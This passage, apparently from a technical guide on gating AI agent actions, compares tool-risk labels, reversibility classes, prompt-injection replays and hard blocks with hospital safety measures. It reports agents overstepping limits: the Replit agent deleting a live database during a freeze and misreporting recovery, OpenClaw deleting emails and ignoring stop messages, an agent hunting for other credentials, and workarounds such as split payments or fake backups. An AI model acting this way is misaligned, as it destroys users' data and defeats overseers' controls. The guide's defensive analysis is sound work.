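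The labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. During the design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use a label that it could not trust. As a compromise, the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), now requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A company can reasonably use the labels on its internal tools to decide when to ask for approval. For a tool from an unknown supplier, it needs a control that works even if the label is false, such as a block on network access.

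Many suppliers don't use the labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found no labels on 58.8% of them. Suppliers mostly labeled either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122 servers).

Only 12.9% of the 98,291 tools counted in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) had a destructive label that applied, and 3.1% were labeled as able to destroy something. A larger share, 65.8%, had a value for the destructive label, but most of those tools were also labeled read-only, which makes the destructive label irrelevant. A single large publisher accounted for much of this read-only group.

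The true share of destructive tools is probably much higher. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports that two coders reviewed 40 software repositories and judged 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) to be destructive. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but sampling alone seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. About 90% of the destructive tools had no server-side confirmation, so the harness must often provide the only check.

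The word "destructive" is also ambiguous. In a separate sample of 60 tools, the coders disagreed about five, all involving actions they considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. A yes-or-no label does not distinguish an action that is hard to undo from one that does serious damage.

### Comparing the classes with the labels

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers and gave each a class. They then translated the protocol's labels into the same classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, destructive closed-world tools became R3, and non-destructive closed-world tools became R1. No combination of labels produces R2, because the protocol has no way to express compensation.

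The researchers could verify the labels for 481 of the tools. The translated labels differed from the registry for 118 of them (24.5%), with 85 stricter and 33 more lenient. They also had 150 of the classes reviewed, and 148 received a rating. Breaking both comparisons down by class shows where the disagreements are.

| Registry class | Tools | Matching labels | Matching review ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
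| R0 | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
| Total | 536 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

Most of the agreement between the labels and the registry comes from tools that only read. Among the other 178 tools with verified labels, the two agreed on 83, or 47%. If a harness requires approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the labels instead of the registry would change whether 61 tools need approval. It would remove the requirement for 20 tools, including 10 that the registry rates R4 but their suppliers label read-only, and add it for the other 41.

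The registry is itself a draft that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, so none of this proves that the labels are wrong. The review does little to validate the registry, because the only reviewer was Sufi, one of the two authors, who approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. Waghmare and Sufi say that this is not independent agreement.

The overall match was 75 in 148 (51%), but the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and these are rare in the registry and hard to classify. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%.

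The ratings matched for 58 of 68 tools at the two ends of the scale but for only 17 of 80 in the middle. Agreement was lowest for R1, where the review confirmed one of 31 tools and moved the other 30 to stricter classes. This matters because R1 is the highest class at which an agent may act without asking. A developer can probably trust a quick judgment that a tool only reads or that it discloses information, but should test any claim that an action is fully restorable.

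### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also used records of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to calculate which calls a gate based on their classes would have stopped for approval. The runs came from AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Of these runs, 1,209 were harmless and 949 contained a planted attack.

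The gate's rating of a call also depended on earlier calls. Once the agent had read any data, the gate raised the rating to R4 for every call that could send data out, unless the developer had approved the destination. The protocol's blog post similarly notes that a tool that searches emails is fairly safe until the agent also has a tool that can send their contents to a stranger.

The attacker's goal was achieved in 47 runs, and in 29 of them the researchers could identify the action responsible. They compared three rules:

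| Rule | Attack actions gated, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask from R2 upward, tracking earlier reads | 29 | 1,904 |

The perfect score depends on treating a web page request as a possible leak. An agent can hide private data in the address it requests. All 11 additional catches came from this choice, and the score dropped back to 18 when the researchers treated such requests as ordinary reads. A simpler rule that required confirmation for every write and every request to an unapproved website might have done as well.

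The classes also did not reduce the number of approval requests, although they were meant to separate routine writes from dangerous ones. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, which produced 1,819 of the requests, the gate requested approval exactly as often as the rule about writes. Apparently almost every write in those tasks was R2 or higher. The replay also gave the agent no pre-approved budget for R2 actions, so the five classes led to only two outcomes, acting or asking for approval. A budget for small refunds might produce fewer requests, but the replay did not test one. It also could not show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, because the runs had already happened.

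### Searching for a way back

A registry contains somebody's prior judgment about each tool. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead have the harness search for a specific way to undo each call before it runs. The search has four steps:

1. The harness reconstructs the current state from the database and the calls that it has executed, ignoring the agent's own account.
2. It looks in a handwritten table for actions that would undo the proposed call.
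3. It checks their conditions against the current state and assembles a sequence of undo steps.
4. It scores each step from 0 to 1, gives the sequence the score of its weakest step, and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

If π is the sequence and u is a step in it, the score is:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

A step's score depends on how the table relates it to the original action. The weight w, between 0 and 1, represents the confidence of the person who wrote the entry.

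| Relation | Example | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact inverse | Another tool restores the same field | w |
| Reversible under a condition | Changing the baggage on the same reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensable | Changing flights back and paying the price difference | w(1 − loss) |
| Consumes something irreplaceable | Using up a single-use certificate | 0 |
| Has an outside effect | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

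Suppose an agent cancels the wrong flight reservation. It can book the flight again, but the airline will issue a new reservation number and may charge a fee, so the action is compensable. With a weight of 0.9, a loss of 10% gives a score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81, which just passes, and a loss of 5% gives 0.855. These are the two compensable scores among POLAR's approved plans, though other weights and losses could produce them. A loss of 15% would give 0.765, and the harness would block the cancellation. The largest acceptable loss at this weight is about 11%.

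Taking the minimum makes sense when a step is impossible to undo. A plan whose steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.81 gets 0.81, and adding an outside email reduces it to 0, however easy the other steps are to undo. But the minimum ignores losses that add up. A plan with five steps at 0.81 scores the same as a plan with one, although the user may have to pay five fees. POLAR adds up the losses, but only to choose between plans that have already passed.

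The formula also combines uncertainty and cost in one number. A score of 0.81 could mean a free recovery that might fail or a recovery that is certain to work but costs 19%. A person deciding whether to allow the call would want to know which. The harness also never tests the undo steps before it approves the call, so the plan might not work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in three domains, attempting 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Average task reward, which reflects how well the agent completed the customer's task, rose in 8 of the 18. Four of those were in the airline domain, where the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, reward rose for only one model and fell by 0.24 for gpt-oss-120B. The two models that did best on airline tasks without a gate did worse with POLAR on both airline and retail tasks,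 so the gains may not carry over to today's much stronger agents.

The retail losses probably occurred because POLAR blocked gpt-oss-120B from processing returns 150 times. POLAR treats returning an item as an outside effect and gives it a score of 0. Customers often want to return items, and an agent cannot serve them well if the harness refuses legitimate returns because they cannot be reversed.

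Reward does not measure how much harm the gate prevents. An agent can lose reward because the gate blocked a legitimate request, or gain it because the gate blocked a harmless mistake. Kang and colleagues did not label the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so POLAR's miss rate and false alarm rate are unknown.

One of the paper's comparisons also casts doubt on the value of the search. In it, POLAR was restricted to exact inverses. The airline table contains none, so the gate blocked nearly every change. For one small model, this restricted version raised reward by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in a separate comparison, a difference well within the margin of error. That model may have benefited simply from making fewer changes.

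### Severity and authorization

Suppose an agent updating a hospital's pharmacy software is about to raise a maximum dose from 10 mg to 100 mg. The harness has saved the old settings, the agent can write them back, and nobody outside has seen the change. The change appears to be R1, so the agent makes it and sends a notification. Two hours later, a pharmacist reads the notification and restores the settings exactly. By then, a doctor has ordered ten times the intended dose, the software has accepted the order, and a nurse has given the dose to the patient.

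Restoring the settings could not undo the injury. Once the doctor acted on the changed limit, the change no longer met the conditions for R1. But the harness had to choose a class before the call, when it could not know who would rely on the new limit or how soon. Waghmare and Sufi similarly warn that a compensable action (R2) can hurt people before anyone compensates them. Severity therefore needs its own assessment, covering how much damage the action could do before somebody reverses it.

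The opposite case, an action that cannot be undone but would do little harm, is more common. An email that confirms a meeting time is R4 because the sender cannot recall it, but a mistake in it would rarely matter much. Under the suggested policy, an email assistant could not send even this message without authorization. L3M deals with such cases by limiting an action's reach in advance. An agent cannot take back code it has sent to a shared repository, but L3M lets it send code without asking if a person has already specified which repositories it may use. This restricts where the agent can send code but not what it sends. As Eisenach and colleagues point out, an agent that can read a secret key could copy it into a file and send it to an approved repository.

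Whether an action can be undone is separate from whether it was authorized. The agent that deleted promotional emails when the user had asked only for suggestions may have left them all recoverable in a trash folder, but it still did something the user had not allowed. A payroll run may be entirely authorized and impossible to reverse. Eisenach and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that their system will allow a reversible action taken for a bad reason.

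A harness can record these three judgments separately and apply the strictest gate that any of them requires. The dose change would then need a pharmacist's approval because of its severity, even with a perfect backup. The meeting confirmation could go out under a standing permission for routine messages to people already on the invitation.

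## Blocking an action outright

An agent that answers questions about customers' bills has no reason to delete the billing database. Its developer could tell it not to, ask a person to approve each deletion, or give it no way to delete anything. Only the last still works when the model misreads its instructions and the person approving deletions has stopped paying attention. Patient-safety specialists have long favored safeguards of this kind, and hospitals have learned some of the drawbacks.

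### How hospitals rank safeguards

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, ranks safety measures by how little they depend on human attention. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness* gives examples for each level. ISMP ranked only the hospital measures, so the last column below is an analogy.

| Leverage | Type of measure | Hospital example | Rough equivalent for an agent |
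| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Forcing functions | Spinal syringe that does not fit intravenous tubing | No deletion tool |
| High | Barriers and fail-safes | Tubing that stops the flow when it comes out of the pump | Credential that expires when the task ends |
| High | Automation and computerization | Data passing directly between pump and patient record | Harness that fills in the account number |
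| Medium | Standardization and protocols | Standard drug concentrations | Fixed refund amounts |
| Medium | Redundancies | Independent double-check | Checking model |
| Medium | Warnings, reminders, checklists | Pump warning that a nurse can dismiss | Soft alert |
| Low | Rules and policies | Written policy on confirming identity | Instruction in the prompt |
| Low | Education and information | Annual skills assessment | Documentation that the model reads |
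| Low | Suggestions to "be more careful" | Reminder not to rush | "Double-check before deleting" |

Written policies are near the bottom because people often break them. A rule layer in a harness also consists of written rules, but it is much stronger than a hospital policy because software applies it to every call.

ECRI bases the order on human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment, rather than on trials that compare the levels. Rankings also differ between organizations. The NCPS, the patient-safety center of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, puts interlocks in its strongest group but software changes in the middle one, while ISMP puts computerization near the top. This difference matters for agents because almost all their safeguards are software.

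Some researchers doubt that medicine should use such rankings at all. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, used a similar scale from workplace safety to classify 42 safety measures that teams at four UK hospitals had planned. Thirty-five counted as weak and only one as strong. Hospitals may be bad at designing safeguards, but the researchers suggest that the scale may be at fault because it ignores whether a measure fits the hazard. If staff do not know how to carry out a procedure, training might help more than new equipment. The study did not test how well the measures worked, so it provides no evidence that the weak ones did as well as strong ones would have. The point about fit is still a good one, and a later trial of a limit on open patient records supports it.

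### Taking potassium chloride off the wards

Doctors use potassium chloride to treat low blood potassium, which can itself be fatal. Injecting it undiluted can stop the heart. Hospitals used to keep the concentrate on ordinary wards, in plastic ampoules that looked much like those for salt solution and sterile water. Nurses use these two fluids to flush intravenous lines and dissolve antibiotics. According to *Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998), accidental injections of the concentrate killed five to ten patients a year in the United States.

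In 2002, the UK's National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals in England and Wales to restrict the concentrate to intensive care and similar units and to use diluted solutions on other wards. NPS MedicineWise's *High-risk medication alert* notes that safety organizations in the US, Canada and Australia also recommended replacing the ampoules with premixed bags.

Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, inspected 207 clinical areas in 20 hospital trusts soon after the deadline. They searched the drug cupboards and trolleys themselves and found the concentrate in five (4%) of the 125 areas not authorized to have it. Only one of the five was a general ward. Just 30% of the junior doctors they interviewed had heard of the alert, but even those who hadn't could not pick up the wrong ampoule on a ward that no longer stocked the concentrate.

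The alert also required staff to record each use of the concentrate and get a second signature, which, unlike the removal, depended on attention. Inspectors found recording errors in 20 areas. Only the 87 areas that stocked the drug would have had anything to record, so the error rate was about 23%, compared with 4% for the removal. The comparison is rough because a record book covers weeks of entries, while a cupboard inspection covers one day.

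Removing the drug caused problems. Staff caring for patients who could tolerate little fluid complained about the effort of getting the concentrate at night, when every hospital pharmacy in the study was closed. One hospital waited three months for premixed glucose bags, and its assistant chief pharmacist warned that people would go back to the ampoules if the supply was unreliable. The replacement also carried a risk, because some of the premixed solutions were stronger than clinicians were used to. One consultant injected one of these stronger solutions directly into a patient's vein.

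The study measured where hospitals kept the drug, not how many patients died, and the hospitals had about six weeks' notice of the inspection. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) rated the evidence for keeping concentrated solutions off wards as "limited." But this precaution works so directly that the lack of a trial is less worrying than it would be for a warning or a training course.

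### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine that could treat tumors with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong as the one it used for electron treatment. A turntable put a target and a filter in the path of this beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the strong beam without the filter.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent radiation overdoses. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer replaced many of them with software checks. Leveson reports in *Medical Devices* that hospitals installed 11 of these machines, which gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

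One of these accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, noticed the mistake and corrected it. The screen showed the settings as verified. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that showed the patient had received far too little radiation. An operator could dismiss this kind of stop with one key, up to five times in a row. She pressed it, and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident.

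The operator had good reason to think the stop was unimportant, because the machine stopped often. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose malfunctions on some days. The stop was in effect a soft alert, and by then it was the only safeguard against a second overdose.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that was implicated in the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler. The error hurt nobody on the Therac-20 because hardware interlocks limited its consequences. The manufacturer eventually fitted the Therac-25 with a separate circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse.

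The 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no explanation of where the number came from. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that designers of medical devices, aircraft and other safety-critical systems still often replace hardware interlocks with software.

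Most agents act only on other software, so their developers usually cannot add a mechanical interlock. The developers can still keep a check separate from what it checks. A bank's own cap, for example, is separate from the agent's harness. A limit that the model has to track in its own notes will fail if the model miscounts.

### Why an instruction is not an interlock

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze," meaning nothing was to change. According to Fortune, the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent still had access to the database and permission to delete from it.

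The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. A harness that relied on this agent to judge whether an action was reversible would have received the wrong answer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases leaves the agent unable to make the same mistake, which a more strongly worded freeze would not have done.

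Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action "until I tell you to." It began deleting emails anyway. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

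Yue's explanation, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), was that the inbox was too large for the model's context. This triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a shorter summary, and the summary left out her instruction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the testing could not have revealed the problem.

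*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This does not refute her explanation, since her question would have put the instruction back into the context. Whether or not her explanation is right, the agent could delete emails because its credential allowed deletion. With read-only permission, it could have made the same suggestions but would have been unable to delete anything.

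Stopping the agent was also harder than it should have been. Yue sent four messages from her phone in about three minutes, the last in capital letters, but the agent kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Like the original instruction, her messages were text that worked only if the model followed it. A control on her phone that ended the program or withdrew its access to her email would not have depended on the model's response.

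### Six ways to block an agent

A developer can remove an agent's means of doing harm, or leave them in place and limit how the agent uses them. The six safeguards below run roughly from strongest to weakest. This order assumes the developer has built each one well, since a sandbox with security holes may protect less than a careful set of rules.

The strongest way to block an action is not to supply the tool for it. If the support agent has no tool for deleting accounts, it cannot request a deletion, even if it makes a mistake, is manipulated by an attacker or pursues a goal of its own. In the tool-filter tests described earlier, unauthorized calls fell to zero when the filter removed forbidden tools from the registry. Somebody else must then do the legitimate deletions. Often the developer can supply a narrower tool instead. For example, "archive email" could replace "delete email," and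 "refund this invoice" could replace "send payment." The safeguard fails if another tool can do the same thing. An agent with a general command line can delete files without a deletion tool, and it can probably send emails and alter databases too.

A credential limited to the task is nearly as strong, because the outside system enforces it. The support agent's credential might allow it to read invoices and refund one customer's payments until the end of the conversation. The payment company would reject every other request. Developers have to work out which permissions each task needs, and an agent with too few will get stuck halfway, so they are tempted to issue one broad credential for everything. Some services also combine permissions that developers would prefer to separate, such as editing and deleting records.

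Giving an agent limited credentials does not restrict it if it can find broader ones. One agent in Anthropic's incident log responded to a login failure by searching the computer for other credentials. Developers should therefore assume that an agent can use any credential stored on the machine where it runs.

Separating test systems from production, the live systems that customers use, prevents errors like the one at Replit. An agent can then delete the test database without affecting customers. The developer has to pay for a second copy and keep it up to date, and the copy may be smaller or simpler than the real system, as Yue's test inbox was. Finished work still has to move to production, so that step needs its own safeguard. The network and credentials must enforce the separation, because the security tests that reached real systems show that telling a model it is in a simulation is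 not enough.

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files and network addresses that the developer has allowed. Unlike separate databases, which protect particular data, a sandbox restricts everything the agent runs, including commands that nobody foresaw. It suits work that needs little from outside, such as analyzing a spreadsheet or writing code. Booking a flight or answering an email requires a connection to outside systems, and each connection is a possible way out of the sandbox. The sandbox software also has flaws, and models that can break into a company's network can presumably find some of them.

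Amount and rate limits cap the loss from errors that get through. If the support agent can refund at most $100 at a time and make 50 refunds a day, it can lose at most $5,000 a day. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of Yue's emails. An amount limit alone is not enough, because an agent could split a $5,000 payment into 50 smaller ones. The count also has to cover all agents that use the same account, or ten agents with separate limits could lose $50,000. Limits can block unusual but legitimate work, such as refunding everyone after a billing error. They also don't prevent a single small mistake that cannot be undone, such as sending one email to the wrong person.

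A rule layer checks each proposed call against fixed, written rules. It might refuse any command that skips verification, or any payment to an account not on an approved list. The same call always gets the same result, so a developer can test the rules in advance, and no text the agent reads can create an exception. This safeguard is last on the list because the agent still has tools that can do harm, so the rules must cover every harmful use.

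Rules that block an action often fail to stop it, since most actions can be done in several ways. A rule that blocks one deletion command may miss a script that does the same thing, just as limits on a web-fetching tool missed shortened links. As with the rules for classifying calls, listing what is permitted is safer than listing what is forbidden, but it blocks more legitimate work, and the list needs updating whenever the work changes.

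### Two trials of blocking too much

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Starting in August 2006, researchers at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia tested a nearly hard stop on this combination in a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians. One group received the new block, and the other followed the usual practice. The researchers wanted clinicians who saw an alert to go at least 10 minutes without reordering the drug that had triggered it.

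Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and to 20 of 148 without it (13.5%). The trial ended early, in February 2007, because the block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others, all of whom needed treatment immediately.

At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have led to about 26 desired responses, so the block added about 85, or roughly 21 for each delay. Whether that justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 would otherwise have led to serious bleeding, and the trial's main measure counted orders, not injuries. Calling a response "desired" also assumes that the combination was wrong for the patient. For some patients, both drugs may have been worth the risk, and the block would have been a false alarm.

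The second trial tested whether limiting clinicians to one open patient record reduces wrong-patient orders. Interruptions cause most of these errors, and clinicians had described switching between records during an interruption and then ordering in the wrong one. US guidance therefore recommended in 2016 that software display only one patient's record at a time. The trial randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system to a limit of one open record or four. It ran from October 2015 to April 2017, covered more than 12 million orders, and used the retract-and-reorder measure to find errors.

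The unit of comparison was the order session, a series of orders by one clinician for one patient.

| Setting | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, limit of one | Limit of four | Sessions with one record open under the limit of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |

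None of the differences between the two limits was statistically significant. Clinicians who could open four records still completed about two-thirds of their sessions with only one open, so the trial had less power to detect an effect than its size suggests. Overall, the result is compatible with anything from a 10% reduction in the odds of an error to a 20% increase. The results from emergency departments are more informative, because nearly two-thirds of sessions there involved more than one open record. The limit must have changed the way many of those clinicians worked, but their error rate was about the same.

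One possible reason is that the limit did not address the cause. An interrupted doctor can close one record, open another and still lose track of which patient it belongs to. The revised guidance instead puts more emphasis on showing the patient's photograph, which helps a doctor notice the wrong record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that two large studies without random assignment found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph was on the screen.

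Clinicians also worked around the limit. Weatherford and colleagues describe some who used a colleague's login to open a second record, or gave orders verbally for someone else to enter. Both workarounds are riskier than having two records open and leave a misleading log. If this happened during the trial, some errors may have been counted under the wrong clinician. The revised guidance, completed in 2024, dropped the limit because it did not seem to reduce errors. An editorial published with the trial had warned that such limits slow clinicians down and can cause other kinds of errors, according to EP Monthly, a magazine for emergency doctors.

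### When to block

A simple calculation can help a developer decide whether a block is worthwhile. Let p be the share of the blocked actions that are harmful, H the average loss when a harmful one goes ahead, and C the average cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better than allowing when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (H + C)

Suppose an agent updates suppliers' bank details, and a fraudulent change costs the company $40,000 on average. If blocking a genuine change wastes $50 of a clerk's time, blocking is worthwhile if at least one change in about 800 is fraudulent. If blocking a genuine change delays a delivery and costs $10,000, at least one in five must be fraudulent. The Philadelphia trial was a hard case because both kinds of error could cause serious harm. Failing to block a dangerous order could lead to bleeding, and blocking an appropriate one could leave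 an infection or clot untreated.

The clearest candidates for a block are therefore actions that could do severe damage and that the agent almost never needs, such as deleting backups, turning off logging or granting itself new permissions. For actions it needs every day, a narrower tool or a limit is usually better. A review of hard stops in hospitals, reported by TechTarget, mentions a study in which clinicians readily accepted them, probably because they were rare. The calculation also assumes the block works. If the agent can easily get the same result another way, the company incurs C and still risks losing H.

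#### Providing an exception route

An exception route lowers C, the cost of blocking a genuine change. If a supplier can get a genuine change approved within an hour, and this reduces C from $10,000 to $500, then blocking is worthwhile once about one change in 80 is fraudulent. This holds only if the person who grants exceptions can recognize the fraudulent changes.

The potassium chloride alert succeeded partly because wards could still get potassium when they needed it. At night, a ward could borrow a premixed bag from another ward, use the emergency cupboard or, if that was not enough, call a pharmacist. Most of the trusts could also supply the concentrate to an unauthorized ward for a named patient.

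An exception for an agent should be just as specific. A person, or a system the agent does not control, approves one action with exact inputs, and the approval expires after use. Someone has to be available to give approval whenever the agent is working, which may be all night. For urgent actions, the developer can prepare a limited alternative, such as freezing a suspicious payment without cancelling it.

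The refusal message should include instructions for requesting an exception. A bare error message looks like an ordinary technical fault, and agents often respond to faults by trying something else.

#### Noticing workarounds

People and agents can also satisfy an interlock without doing what it is meant to ensure. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcode on a patient's wristband before giving a drug. Weatherford and colleagues report that staff sometimes scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, so the software records a check that never happened. An agent that needs a recent backup before it can alter a database might create an empty file with the right name. The harness should make the backup itself and confirm that the data can be restored from it.

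Developers looking for workarounds can start with the several calls an agent makes after each blocked action. The agent may use a different tool on the same target, search for credentials, or split one large action into small ones. If people approve nearly all requests for an exception, the rule is probably blocking the wrong actions.

An action that bypasses the harness does not appear in the harness's log, but comparing the outside system's records with the calls that the gates approved can reveal it. For example, a payment in the bank's records with no matching approval has bypassed the gates. Lankshear and colleagues similarly searched the cupboards because policies and interviews might not have revealed what was in them, and they suggested random checks every year in case the ampoules returned.

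## Asking a person to confirm

An exception route needs someone to decide whether to grant the exception. With many harnesses, users make such decisions throughout the day. The agent proposes a command, and the harness pauses until the user clicks "approve" or "deny." This confirmation step prevents harm only if the user notices that something is wrong, understands what the action would do, and can refuse it.

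Asking a person to confirm an action can fail because they click without reading or because the prompt tells them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". Even a user who reads this command carefully can't tell what it will do, because the script's contents are not on the screen. The paper analyzes 290 reports of file incidents involving agents. User review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of those and prompts that told the user too little in 31, so a few involved both.

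Refusing a request can be hard even for someone who understands it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure, not trust in the agent. A developer with a deadline may approve a request they dislike.

### Checking the patient's identity

Hospitals have compared several confirmation designs on the same error, an order for the wrong patient. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues report a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 order sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. One group ordered as usual. The second group saw a box with the patient's name, sex and age when the order screen opened, and could dismiss it with a single click. The third group had to enter the patient's initials,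 sex and age to unlock the order screen.

The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 41% (29% to 50%). The intervals do not overlap, so re-entry was almost certainly better, but it still failed to prevent more than half of the errors.

Typing a patient's initials works better than clicking to confirm, probably because a clinician can click without reading but cannot type initials without knowing them. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week project in which clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and birth year, and wrong-patient orders fell by 35%. Staff told the project team that they had noticed the wrong name before typing anything. If these anecdotes are typical, the software rarely catches a mismatch itself, and the prompt works by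 making clinicians look at the name.

A forced pause can also make people check what they are confirming. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a dialog that five New York emergency departments added to the start of each order session. It showed the patient's full name, birth date and record number, and clinicians could not close it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and after two years they were still 24.8% below the original rate. The study was not randomized, but the initial reduction remained when the researchers used inpatients as a comparison group.

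Clinicians looked at the dialog for 4.2 seconds on average. It appeared about 1,300 times for each error it prevented, so the departments used 1.5 hours of physician time per error prevented. NEJM Journal Watch puts the time at 2.1 minutes per shift, which works out to about 30 dialogs.

Displaying patient photographs takes none of the clinician's time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) compared orders placed in a Boston emergency department with and without the patient's photograph at the top of the record. Among 2.6 million orders, the error rate was 133 per 100,000 with a photograph and 186 without. After adjustment for differences such as how ill the patients were, the odds of an error were 43% lower with a photograph. The hospital spent less than $1,600 on cameras and accessories.

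Salmasian and colleagues write that this effect is larger than those of earlier interventions. But they calculated it per order, while Adelman and colleagues counted order sessions. Per session, the reduction with photographs was 35%, slightly smaller than the one with re-entry. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found a 40% reduction per session at three children's hospitals. Neither hospital system assigned photographs at random, so photographed patients may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

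| Design | What the clinician does | Fewer wrong-patient orders | Time per use | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity box | Clicks once | 16% | One click | Randomized trial |
| Re-entry | Enters initials, sex and age | 41% | 6.6 seconds | Randomized trial |
| Delay | Waits 2.5 seconds, then confirms | 30%, then 25% after two years | 4.2 seconds | Before-and-after comparison |
| Photograph, adults | Nothing | 35% | None | Observational |
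| Photograph, children | Nothing | 40% | None | Observational |

(The first three rows use the odds or rate in each study's own unit; the photograph rows are per order session.)

All five results rely on the retract-and-reorder measure, which counts only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected. This could bias the comparison in either direction. A confirmation step might make clinicians more alert after they order, so they correct more of the remaining errors and the step looks worse than it is. Or it might reassure them that they have already checked, so they correct fewer errors and the step looks better than it is.

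More distinctive names can also reduce errors. Newborns often enter hospital records under temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson." When one newborn intensive care unit switched to names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson," the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. The agent that tried to cancel the job with the most similar name also had to choose among similar names.

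### Alerts that people dismiss

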